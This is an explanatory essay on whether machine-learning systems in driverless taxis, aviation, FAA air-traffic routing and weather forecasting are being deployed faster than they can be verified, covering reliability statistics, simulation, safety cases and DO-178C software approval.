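# Is AI spreading through driving, aviation, air-traffic routing and weather forecasting faster than people can verify it?

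## What AI does in these systems today, and what it would mean for checking to fall behind

Artificial intelligence in transport and weather forecasting mostly means machine learning, in which engineers fit a model to large amounts of data and the model, rather than written rules, determines what the software does. This software now drives taxis with nobody at the wheel, suggests flight routes to air-traffic planners and produces forecasts that weather services use every day, and it is beginning to enter aircraft. Mistakes in all of these fields can kill people, either directly in a vehicle or indirectly through a missed storm warning, and all of the fields have long traditions of checking equipment before anyone relies on it. Critics fear that this software is spreading faster than people can check it.

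Members of the US Congress voiced that fear in the autumn of 2026. In September the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation and runs its air-traffic control, began using SMART, a new routing tool, around Washington. The FAA's one-page summary, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, describes software that predicts traffic flows and proposes routes and departure times before flights leave. In October, more than two dozen lawmakers asked the FAA to pause its use because they had "not seen any safety evaluation and testing reports", according to Shepardson's *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool*. The FAA extended the tool nationwide on 10 November. Two dozen House Democrats then objected to the "sudden expansion of a largely untested system", according to CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation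 AI tool*.

A committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science and engineering, wrote in *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) that developers had put systems into public use "without ensuring the safety properties that can keep the public safe". It attributed this to a gap between machine-learning researchers and safety engineers, who have different methods, standards and cultures and seldom talk to each other. The committee makes this charge in general terms, without naming a product, so it is better read as a criticism of how the field works than as a finding about any one car or tool.

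One answer from the people who run these systems is that most of the software only advises. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has called SMART "dumb AI". FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* covered the tool's launch, where he promised that a human would always manage the airspace. FAA administrator Bryan Bedford told a House hearing on 1 December that the agency keeps the tool apart from the systems controllers use to separate aircraft, as MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation* reported.

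Another answer is staged release. *Data and AI for Operational Safety* (2026), a Flight Safety Foundation discussion paper that came out of a mid-2026 meeting of about 240 aviation professionals in Brussels, recommends small first steps, with wider use only after a tool has been shown to perform safely. The paper says that AI safety tools in aviation have no clearly defined route to approval. It recommends staged use over waiting for one, so even a cautious industry expects some use before the formal rules are in place.

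Driverless-car companies go further and claim that their systems already do better than people. In its own comparison, Waymo, which is owned by Alphabet, reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that the company's taxis served 14 US cities by September 2026.

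Each of these answers applies to only some of the systems. The first does not apply to driverless cars, because they do not advise anyone, and Waymo's crash record is not evidence about a routing tool.

### The terms

Verification means checking that a system meets its stated requirements. Validation means checking that it does what people need in the conditions where they use it. If automatic windscreen wipers are required to start within a second of water reaching the sensor, a technician can verify that with a spray bottle. Validation would include checking whether the driver can see the road in sleet behind a lorry, and wipers that meet the requirement can still fail this check. Meteorologists use "verification" to mean comparing a forecast with the weather that followed, for instance 20 millimetres of predicted rain with the 5 millimetres in the gauge.

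A learned component is a part of a system, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training data and not from written rules. One example is the phone feature that finds every photograph of a dog. Operating conditions (engineers say "operational design domain") are the roads, weather, speeds and other circumstances for which a maker or regulator has approved a system. A driverless shuttle allowed to circle an airport car park only by day and in dry weather has narrow operating conditions.

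Driver assistance steers and brakes while a human driver must watch and stay responsible. A family car that keeps its lane and distance on a motorway is an example, at Level 2 on the industry's scale from Level 0 to Level 5. An automated driving system does the whole driving task within set conditions and needs no human driver, as in a driverless taxi, which is at Level 4. At Level 3, the car drives but a person must take over when alerted. Evidence about one level transfers poorly to another because the human has a different job at each.

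An advisory tool recommends an action, and a person accepts or rejects it. Examples include SMART and a phone that proposes a detour around a traffic jam.

Much of the automation in these fields uses no machine learning. A conventional aircraft autopilot holds height and heading by following control laws that engineers wrote. Anti-lock brakes also follow engineered rules, and traditional weather models compute forecasts from the equations of physics. Aviation's safety record with this older kind of engineering sets a high standard for AI. The National Academies cite a fatality risk for commercial jets in 2022 of 0.11 per million flights, which is equivalent to taking one flight a day for about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident. That record also reflects the work of pilots, controllers and mechanics.

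SMART is a learned system, which Davis, in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?*, describes as predictive machine learning rather than generative AI. House Democrats worried in a letter, quoted in FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*, that the tool might "hallucinate safety-critical information". Hallucination is chiefly a fault of systems that generate text. A predictive model is more likely to misjudge a storm or a queue of aircraft, and the planner who reads the prediction may get no more warning of that error than of a hallucination.

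### Why a learned component is harder to check than written code

Safety engineers traditionally follow a V-shaped process. On the way down, they write requirements, turn them into a design and then into code. On the way up, they test each piece, then each assembly, then the whole system, against the matching requirement. An inspector can ask which requirement a line of code serves, or which test covers a given requirement.

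A learned component breaks that trail. The National Academies explain that its specification is a set of training examples. Nobody has found a way to state exactly what makes an image contain a car, so there is no exact written requirement to trace. Training produces a network with millions or billions of numerical parameters, and engineers cannot read through them to find the gaps in what the network learned.

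Good results on test data also don't establish how the component will behave elsewhere. The committee describes a system that could tell bears from dogs, but researchers discovered that it was relying on the snow in the background of the bear pictures. It would have scored well on similar photographs but could fail on a picture of a bear on grass. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system was trained or tested on and those in which it is used. Training also tends to lower average error by sacrificing accuracy on rare cases, which are often the ones that matter in safety work.

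The natural remedy is to have the system detect situations it can't handle and slow down or stop. This helps, but the detector usually relies on learned components, so it makes errors too. To test whether the detector notices novel objects, engineers need examples of them, but once they have examples they will want to train on them, and the objects are then no longer novel. Engineers can hold some examples back for testing, but the resulting error rate is valid only if those examples resemble the novel objects the system later encounters. The committee says no one can test this assumption before deployment.

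The committee also notes that an error rate of 5% is considered excellent on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, while safety standards for critical subsystems require failure rates below one in a billion. These rates differ by a factor of 50 million, but the comparison is rough because the first is measured per photograph and the second is for failures of a whole subsystem. A car sees the same pedestrian in many successive images and through several kinds of sensor, so one wrong label need not cause a failure. Still, no plausible amount of averaging makes the gap trivial, and the committee concludes that statistical learning alone essentially cannot close it. It wants the surrounding system designed on the assumption that errors will happen, so that, for instance, a car slows down and leaves more room when its cameras cannot identify an object ahead.

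It also concludes that a system in an open world, where new kinds of objects and events keep turning up, needs a permanent loop in which its makers find novelties, collect data on them and retrain. Some of the checking therefore has to happen after release. This weakens the simplest complaint, that the makers released a system before they knew everything, because that is true of every learned system on a public road. Careful makers differ from careless ones in how much use they allow before the evidence comes in, and in what they do when an error appears.

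### Four sectors in late 2026

How much a human can do about an error varies widely. Waymo employs remote staff whom its cars can consult. According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), the company told a senator that these workers "do not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle". However, some of them could prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph, which Waymo said had happened only in training. Particle News' *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for U.S. Robotaxis, Says Humans Don’t Drive* gives the connection's median one-way delay as about 150 milliseconds from American centres and 250 from abroad.

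Those milliseconds are a poor guide to how quickly a person could stop a mistake. The staff advise only when the car requests help, they do not passively watch the video feeds, and the car can reject their advice. A car that misreads a scene without registering any doubt sends no request. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 staff on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. There is also some risk that a car will follow dangerous advice. After an inquiry into seven operators, Senator Markey's office noted that every company claimed its cars would ignore such advice, but that a federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car casts doubt on the claim.

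SMART's suggestions go through more people before anyone acts on them. According to AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, FAA specialists in Washington study the output and send recommendations to a national command centre in Virginia, which forwards them to individual facilities, where local managers decide whether to act. Controllers keep aircraft apart throughout.

Most of the AI uses that the Flight Safety Foundation lists in aircraft operations are analysis and decision support, such as sorting incident reports and looking for patterns in flight data. Machine-learning components on board the aircraft are at an earlier stage. Weather services can compare a machine-learning forecast with one from a physics-based model before issuing a warning.

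| Sector | What the AI does | Its role | Who can override it, and how quickly | How soon an error shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving (driverless taxis) | Perceives the road, plans a path and drives | Controls | No driver aboard; remote staff reply within moments, but only when the car asks, and only with advice | At once in a crash; a near miss may pass unnoticed |
| Aircraft operations | Analyses safety reports and flight data; few learned parts aboard so far | Mostly advises | Safety staff, before they act on the output | Often late, when an expert or a later event contradicts the analysis |
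| Air-traffic routing | Predicts congestion; suggests routes and departure times | Advises | Planners and local managers, usually before departure | Within hours if flights are delayed; a merely inferior route may never show |
| Weather forecasting | Predicts the weather hours to days ahead | Forecasts | Forecasters, before they issue the forecast | When the forecast time arrives |

Weather forecasting has the best feedback of the four. Every forecast can be checked against the weather that follows, and a service can collect thousands of these comparisons in a short time. Serious car crashes are easy to detect but rare, so a long period without one may reflect safety or luck. In air-traffic routing, the saving or loss from a suggestion is always an estimate, because nobody flies the route that the planners turned down.

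### Three questions that evidence can answer

Speed of adoption alone is weak evidence that checking has fallen behind, because makers may check a fast-spreading technology just as quickly or leave a slow-spreading one entirely unchecked. Evidence can show whether AI is outpacing verification only if that question is split into narrower ones. Good answers to some of these can partly make up for bad answers to others. For example, thin evidence at the start is easier to accept when few people are exposed, errors come to light within days and someone can step in. The worrying case is a system whose use keeps growing while all the answers are bad or unknown.

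**Did adequate evidence exist before release?** How much evidence is adequate depends on the harm an error can do. The National Academies define risk by how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and call a system safe when that risk is below a level society tolerates. A tool that proposes departure times can therefore be released on less evidence than a self-driving car. In either case, the developer or regulator has to set the passing standard before seeing the results, because otherwise almost any result can pass. The Flight Safety Foundation warns that a model that works at one airport may fail at another, so the evidence has to be reassessed for each new place of use.

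**Do errors surface and get fixed after release, and how fast?** The time taken to fix an error is only part of the exposure, because a larger fleet drives more miles in that time. Waymo's cars were covering over four million miles a week in February 2026. If a fault in all of them had taken two weeks to find and fix, they would have driven more than eight million miles with it. However, one software correction can reach every car. Models can also get worse with no change to the software, as procedures, aircraft or data sources change, so they still need checking after a first month without errors.

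The claim that an AI tool "only advises" holds only if human supervisors catch errors that testing missed. If a planner approves every recommendation, the software is in effect making the decisions. To catch an error, a supervisor has to notice it, have time to act, have the authority to refuse and still be paying attention after hundreds of correct suggestions. An organisation chart can establish the authority, but checking the rest requires observing supervisors at work, including how often they reject recommendations and whether they reject the right ones.

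## How much testing it would take to show that a system is safe

The most direct way to show that a system is safe is to use it and count the failures. When failures are rare, this takes an enormous amount of use, which a short calculation can estimate.

Let p be the chance of a failure in any one mile, and suppose it is the same for every mile, whatever happened in the miles before. The chance of finishing one mile without a failure is 1 − p, so the chance of finishing n miles without one is (1 − p)^n. After a clean run of n miles, a tester can rule out any value of p that would have made such a run very unlikely. Statisticians commonly draw the line at 5%, which gives:

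(1 − p)^n = 0.05, and so n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

The top of that fraction is almost exactly −3, and when p is small the bottom is almost exactly −p, so n is about 3/p. To support the claim that fewer than one mile in a hundred has a failure, a system would need to drive 299 miles without one by the exact formula, or 300 by the rule of thumb.

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that 95% confidence from such a test means that, if the true failure rate were above the claimed limit, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. This is easy to mistake for a 95% chance that the car meets the limit, but that chance also depends on how good the car was likely to be before anyone tested it.

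Each failure during the test increases the number of miles required. Supporting the same claim takes about 4.7/p miles with one failure and about 6.3/p with two.

### Road deaths and aircraft failures

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the American research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013, 32,719 people died on US roads, or 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles that driverless cars would have to drive without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to drive that far. When the report was published, Google's fleet, the forerunner of Waymo's, had driven 1.3 million miles.

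Safety is easiest to show when a test produces no failures. Kalra and Paddock also asked how far cars would have to drive to measure their failure rate to within 20%, and to show that they are 20% safer than human drivers.

| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
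| The rate is no higher than the human rate, after a run with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| The car's own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
| The car is 20% better than people, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

The figure in the second row is much larger than the first because the precision of a death rate depends on the number of deaths counted. The random error in a count is roughly its square root, so measuring a death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths. The figure in the third row grows as the car's advantage shrinks. Showing a 5% improvement in the death rate would take 215 billion miles of driving.

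A test that allows no deaths also rejects many cars that are safer than human drivers. A car exactly as safe as human drivers has a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. That chance is 22% for a car twice as safe, and only about 75% for a car ten times as safe.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety". Their calculations are still correct, but fleets have grown. According to Jang's *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo reported 170.7 million rider-only miles by the end of 2025 and passed 200 million in February 2026. At four million miles a week, it would take about 19 more weeks to reach 275 million. Waymo can collect enough miles to answer the injury questions in under a year, and its main comparison with human drivers concerns serious injuries. Collecting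 the 11 billion miles needed to answer the question about deaths would still take more than 50 years.

Waymo drove these miles with paying passengers aboard, though, so the data can justify continuing or stopping the service but could not have justified starting it.

Kalra and Paddock also made the problem look easier than it is by treating the human death rate as a known, fixed number. People report only some of their crashes. The death rate also fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a car that matched the drivers of 2013 might be less safe than those of 2030.

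Aviation sets a much harder target. A system whose failure could bring down an airliner must usually have less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* why this is less extreme than it sounds. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

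Under the 3/p rule, showing that a system meets the target takes three billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would fly 30 million hours a year. The test would therefore take 100 years, and the software would have to stay unchanged throughout.

### Why faster or cleverer testing falls short

Engineers were looking for shortcuts in testing long before machine learning. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examined the main ones for NASA. In their example, a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight would run for more than a million years, on average, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once reduces the average wait to 114 years, but one failure is still too few to give a precise rate.

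One shortcut is to extrapolate from progress in debugging. Engineers run a program until it fails, fix the fault, run it again, and fit a curve to the falling failure rate. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six experimental programs. In one of them, removing bugs had cut the chance of failure per input from 98% to under 0.08%. According to the fitted curve, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and finding the 23rd alone would take 340,000 years. For the other programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, so the method takes too long even if the curve is accurate.

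Testing a system faster than it would run in use helps when its inputs are infrequent. If a system receives one input a day and a computer can test an input in a tenth of a second, testing would take about 16 months by Butler and Finelli's formula. A flight-control system, however, handles ten or more inputs a second, so there is little idle time to skip. Weather forecasting is well suited to faster testing, because a model produces only a few forecasts a day and researchers can rerun it on decades of archived weather.

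Another shortcut is to build three versions of a program and use the answer that most of them give. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same hard inputs. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million test cases. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

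Testing cannot easily establish that failures are independent, either. Butler and Finelli imagine software versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, two versions would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably still not reveal it, and engineers who assumed independence would overestimate the system's reliability about a thousandfold. Similarly, combining cameras, lidar and radar makes a driverless car safer, but multiplying their failure rates together requires evidence that conditions such as heavy spray don't blind them at the same time.

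Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by a different argument. They asked what someone with no initial opinion about a program should believe after watching it run for some time without failing. Under their assumptions, after t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of going another t hours without one is t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t). So a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 50:50 chance of lasting another 1,000, and an observer would need to see a billion hours without a failure to have even odds of a billion more.

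They also found diminishing returns in the test records of a real command-and-control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. Testing finds the frequent faults first, so the remaining faults are harder to find and repairing each one improves the system less.

None of this proves that such software is unsafe. Airliners have flown with critical software for decades and have an excellent record, but the question here is what anyone could have known before they flew. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back at their own work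 and objected to readers who had taken from it a fixed limit for all software. They wrote that the limit depends on the system, and that a nuclear shutdown program with a few lines of code is a different problem from an air-traffic network.

### What earlier evidence can add

The 3/p rule leaves out what engineers knew about the system before the test, such as how they designed it, how its components behaved in the laboratory and how its predecessors performed. Bayesian statistics can include this knowledge. The assessor states a prior, meaning a degree of belief in each possible failure rate before the test, and then updates it with the results.

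The prior is hard to state honestly. An engineer may be able to defend the claim "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand" but have no basis for specifying the rest of the prior. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes a method called conservative Bayesian inference, which needs only the partial claim. Of all the complete priors that fit the claim, the method uses the one that gives the most pessimistic answer. Earlier versions handled only tests without failures, and this study extended the method to road tests in which some failures occur.

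The amount of testing needed depends heavily on how confident the assessor is beforehand. Suppose an assessor wants to be 95% sure that a car's death rate is no worse than the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, and is 90% sure before any road test that the car is at least ten times safer than human drivers. In the worst case, the car is either exactly ten times safer than human drivers or only just worse, because these two possibilities are the hardest to tell apart from miles driven without a death. The assessor then needs about 76 million miles without a death, compared with 275 million under the 3/p rule. An assessor who starts out 50% sure needs 300 million, one who starts out 10% sure needs more than 520 million, and one who starts out 95% sure needs no road test.

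Prior evidence can therefore greatly reduce the driving needed. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also found that, with relatively high prior confidence, the method could bring testing down to a feasible amount. But the 90% then has to be justified. Littlewood and Strigini insist that a strong prior needs a scientific foundation, and they show how little a good track record provides. If a development method has produced an adequate system ten times out of ten, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will succeed next time is 11 in 12. That leaves a 1 in 12 chance of failure, far above one in a billion. The calculation also assumes that the eleventh project resembles the other ten, which is doubtful when the new product contains a neural network and the old ones did not.

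*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) notes that researchers have also used conservative Bayesian methods to identify circumstances in which road testing cannot demonstrate the desired reliability.

### When the software or the conditions change

All of these calculations assume that the software stays the same. Driverless-car companies update theirs often, as they should, to fix faults. Jang, who studies how to price insurance for driverless cars, treats each release as a sudden change in the risk. He says the Waymo Driver of mid-2023 "is not the same risk" as that of mid-2024.

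Suppose a company that drives four million miles a week replaces its software every eight weeks. Each version drives 32 million miles, and strictly, the count restarts with the next version. If a version finishes that distance without a death, the 3/p rule supports only the claim that its death rate is below 9.4 per 100 million miles, a limit more than eight times the human rate.

Counting none of the old version's miles is too harsh if the new version is almost the same, and most updates are probably improvements. But Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no upper limit on the harm that fault could do. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity*, a recent paper, describes methods that carry over some confidence from the old version if the assessor can justify assuming that the change was an improvement. A company can support that assumption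 by rerunning its old tests on the new version, which catches old faults that have returned but can miss new ones.

The calculations also assume that the system will meet the same mix of conditions in use as it did in the test. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) argues that a single overall failure rate rarely suits a machine-learning component, because its performance depends so much on its surroundings. For example, a detector might miss one pedestrian in 10,000 in clear weather and one in 100 in heavy rain. In a city where heavy rain falls 1% of the time, it would miss about one in 5,000 overall. If the company moved it, unchanged, to a city where heavy rain falls 20% of the time, it would miss about one in 480, so even an accurate test in the first city would greatly underestimate the failure rate in the second.

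Herd and colleagues propose assessing a system separately in each situation, such as rain at night or a dry afternoon. When they tried this on a detector trained on BDD100K, a public collection of driving footage, they found weaknesses and gaps in the data that a single overall rate had hidden. But each situation needs enough data of its own, so this approach makes the shortage of miles easier to see without fixing it.

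Jang's analysis gives some idea of how far experience in one city applies to another. He used 648 Waymo crashes over about 116 million miles in four metropolitan areas, with more than 90% of the miles in three of them. His model based between 12% and 46% of each city's risk estimate on that city's own record and the rest on the whole fleet's. Sharing evidence between cities predicted crashes much better than treating each city alone, which supports companies that count earlier experience when they expand. Jang also tried to measure which cities resemble each other most, but calculated that it would take about twelve cities to show that this measure helps. With four, an insurer cannot yet demonstrate which old city is the best guide to a new one.

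### Rare events that are rare only one at a time

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, described a further problem in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018). An event may be so rare that it seems reasonable to ignore it. But if there are very many different events this rare, a car will meet one of them fairly often, and usually one it has never met before.

Two imaginary fleets each meet a dangerous surprise once every 100,000 miles. The first fleet faces only ten kinds of surprise, each of which turns up once in a million miles. After three million miles, its engineers will have seen about 95% of the kinds. If they fix what they find, the danger falls to about a twentieth of what it was.

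The second fleet can encounter 100,000 kinds of surprise, each of which occurs once in ten billion miles. After three million miles, it has also had about 30 surprises, nearly all of them different. Its engineers fix all 30, which reduces the danger by 0.03%. The early records of the two fleets look much the same, but these fixes make only the first fleet noticeably safer.

It is an open question which of these is closer to what happens on real roads. Data from ordinary software give Koopman some support. Littlewood and Strigini cite some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. The best reply is that engineers don't have to fix surprises one by one. Slowing down for anything unidentified works for both a fallen mattress and a loose horse, as long as the car notices that it cannot identify them. Training on varied examples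 may also help with situations nobody listed.

Koopman (2025) also doubts that an overall rate is the right thing to measure. He argues in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contribution to an engineers' mailing list, that concentrations of risk matter too, including risk that shifts from one group to another and driving that would be considered negligent if a person did it. A fleet could reduce total deaths while killing more pedestrians, and people could reasonably object to that.

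### Ways round the mileage problem

Simulation is the obvious way to get more test miles. Engineers can replay situations that their cars recorded, change them or invent new ones, and run them on thousands of computers at once. Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged in 2011 that cheap computing had eased the problem they described in 1993. They added that the main doubts then become whether the test equipment represents the world correctly and whether the "oracle", which decides if the system did the right thing, can be trusted.

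When a simulator replays a recorded drive, the recording shows only how others responded to the original car. If the new software brakes earlier, the driver behind would react differently, and the simulator has to predict how. Testing the whole car in simulation requires artificial camera and lidar data that mislead the software in the same ways real data do. Tests that use invented scenarios also assume that somebody thought of the right ones.

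Doubts about the simulator also limit how much confidence its results can give. Suppose engineers think there is a 2% chance that the simulator misrepresents something important, such as how lidar responds to spray. If they cautiously assume the car is unsafe in that case, no number of failure-free simulated miles can make them more than 98% sure the car is safe. They can reduce the 2% only by comparing the simulator with real tests.

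Public evidence from 2025 and 2026 about how well simulation matches the road is thin and mostly indirect. Waymo issued recalls in 2025 after its cars hit gates and chains and passed stopped school buses. Its testing before release had not removed these faults. The recalls show that simulation and Waymo's other tests miss some faults, but not what share, because faults caught in simulation never reach the road. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity*, from August 2026, treats the faithfulness of the data as a research problem, so specialists do not regard it as settled.

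Much simulated driving is uneventful, so engineers also search deliberately for failures. A search program varies the details of a scene, such as the speed of a cyclist or the angle of the sun, keeps the changes that bring the car closer to a crash, and varies those again. This can find crashes in hours that random driving might not produce in years. The method assumes that the simulated crashes could really happen and that near misses lead towards crashes. The second assumption often fails for software. Littlewood and Strigini observe that software failures come from particular, non-obvious combinations of events rather than from too much of some identifiable stress, so there may be no sign that a search is close to one. Even when a search finds 40 crashes for engineers to fix, it doesn't show how often any of them would occur, and finding none could mean either that the car is good or that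 the search is weak.

Engineers can estimate the crash rate with importance sampling, which means simulating dangerous situations far more often than they occur and then scaling the results back down. Suppose the car ahead brakes extremely hard in one encounter in a million, and the driverless car hits it in one of every 100 such cases. The true crash rate is then one in 100 million encounters. Engineers simulating ordinary traffic would need about 100 billion encounters to see 1,000 crashes.

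Instead, they make the car ahead brake hard in half of 200,000 simulated encounters. About 1,000 of those 100,000 hard-braking runs end in a crash. Hard braking is 500,000 times as common in the simulation as on the road, so each simulated crash counts as 1/500,000 of a crash. The weighted total is 0.002 crashes in 200,000 encounters, or one in 100 million. This is the right answer, with a random error of about 3%, and it takes a small fraction of the work.

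The estimate is only as accurate as the assumed frequencies. If drivers really brake that hard once in 200,000 encounters, the true crash rate is five times the estimate, and more runs will not reveal the mistake. The simulation of ordinary encounters has a less obvious weakness. The engineers saw no crashes in 100,000 of these encounters, but by the 3/p rule this shows only that such crashes happen less than about once in 33,000 encounters, a limit 3,000 times the rate they reported. Their result therefore depends on already knowing that ordinary encounters are safe. Importance sampling works best for dangers that engineers already understand, and it does little about Koopman's thousands of unknown ones.

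A company can also release a system in stages, an approach supported by the same formula that gives little support to long-term claims. After t₀ miles without a serious failure, an observer who began with no opinion should put the chance of another t₀ miles without one at 50%, but the chance of another t₀/20 miles at 95%. A fleet that has driven ten million miles without a serious failure can therefore drive half a million more with reasonable confidence, and if those go well, it can go a little further. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity* describes a formal version called confidence bootstrapping, which bases the size of each step on a cautious prediction of failure-free operation over a limited period.

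Expanding in stages limits how many people are exposed when the first serious failure comes, but it doesn't make a failure less likely over the whole expansion. In this example, the fleet doubles its mileage after about 14 steps of 5%. Each step has a 95% chance of success, so the chance that all 14 succeed is about 50%. Staging protects people only if the company notices failures, stops expanding when they occur, and doesn't jump to new conditions between steps.

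Delaying the release of automated vehicles also has risks. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, built a model for exploring such choices and pointed out that small risks early on may lead to larger gains later, because the systems improve with use. This is a serious argument for early release wherever human drivers are killing people in the meantime, but it depends on the systems improving. Early release also puts some road users at risk for the benefit of later ones.

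Another possibility is to require less reliability from the software. Bishop's *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* starts from the problem that testing cannot establish high enough reliability for systems like avionics. But a software failure need not cause an accident if something else can intervene. Littlewood and Strigini mention British nuclear power guidelines that capped the reliability anyone could claim for safety-critical software at one failure in 10,000 demands, so designers had to add separate protection. Testing can support a claim of that size. In a driverless car, the equivalent is a runtime monitor, a simpler and separately checked system that overrides the learned component when that component crosses a limit. The monitor helps only if it works when the main system fails, which again depends on how independent the two are.

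### Safety cases

No single method is enough, so developers increasingly combine them in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It starts with a broad claim, such as that a driverless taxi is safe enough for one city's streets in dry weather. Developers divide this into smaller claims, including ones about detecting pedestrians, handling a failed sensor and training remote staff, and attach evidence to each. This structure makes gaps easier to find, because a reviewer can ask which evidence supports the claim about pedestrians at night and whether it came from the same software version.

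UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case should cover. It sets no maximum crash rate and requires no particular test, so it can apply to very different vehicles, but two companies can follow it and accept different levels of risk. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023), by Favarò and colleagues, describes Waymo's approach. The company considers hazards from the design of the hardware and software, the car's behaviour in traffic and the running of the service. It treats the decision to release as a prediction that experience on the road must continue to confirm.

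A safety case assumes that its author has looked for reasons why the system might be unsafe, and that someone with the knowledge and authority to reject the argument has read it. It also assumes that combining different kinds of evidence justifies more confidence. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that people usually combine evidence informally and often unconvincingly. They calculated that a good development record and a long test without failures together gave more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more. In 2011 they noted that engineers still disagreed about how much reliability they could claim for a system merely because its makers had followed the recommended practices. They wanted assessors to state how confident they are in each claim, including their doubts about assumptions.

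Current practice is some way from that. Herd and colleagues write that complete statistical evidence for a whole system is typically neither available nor required, and that safety cases combine numbers for selected components with qualitative reasoning for the rest. This may be the best available approach, and it is much better than a mileage figure alone. But the qualitative parts depend on judgement, so it matters a great deal who can check them. Waymo has published its method for building a safety case, but the method alone does not let an outsider check whether the evidence for a particular software release was good enough.

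## How aviation approves software, and what can be proved about a neural network

Regulators have approved software for airliners for decades, although no test could show that it meets aviation's target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Instead, they check how engineers developed the software. They use a standard called DO-178C, which the American industry body RTCA issued in 2011 and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, issued as ED-12C. It covers software on board aircraft, so it doesn't apply to ground-based routing tools such as SMART.

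The DO-178C guidelines deliberately set no failure probabilities for software and focus instead on finding and correcting mistakes in development (Pai, 2025, *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*). Engineers set numerical limits on failure for whole functions and for hardware, but they assign software a level based on the worst harm its failure could do. A higher level requires more evidence, more independent review and more thorough tests.

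| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Limit for the whole function, per flight hour | How much of the code the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | Every condition in every decision, each shown to matter by itself |
| B | Hazardous: some deaths or serious injuries | 1 in 10 million | Every decision, with each possible outcome |
| C | Major: possible injuries, much more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | Every statement |
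| D | Minor: slightly smaller safety margins | 1 in 1,000 | No minimum |
| E | No effect on safety | No limit | No minimum |

Developers trace requirements to code and tests. They also measure structural coverage, meaning which parts of the code those tests ran. If some code never ran, either the tests are incomplete or no requirement calls for that code.

Suppose a warning must sound when an aircraft is low and its wheels are up. At level C, a single test in which the warning sounds could run every line of the code. Level B adds a test in which it stays silent. Level A requires three tests: low with the wheels up, low with the wheels down, and high with the wheels up. Together they show that changing either the height or the wheel position alone changes whether the warning sounds.

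Engineers can carry out all these steps on a neural network and learn almost nothing about how it will behave. A network's code is a short program that multiplies its inputs by stored numbers, adds up the results and repeats this many times. Each line traces easily to a requirement such as "multiply these two tables of numbers correctly". Processing one photograph runs nearly every line, so the first test achieves almost complete coverage. But the network's behaviour depends on the stored numbers, and no requirement corresponds to any one of them. Raising the software from level C to level A adds tests of the multiplication, which engineers already trust.

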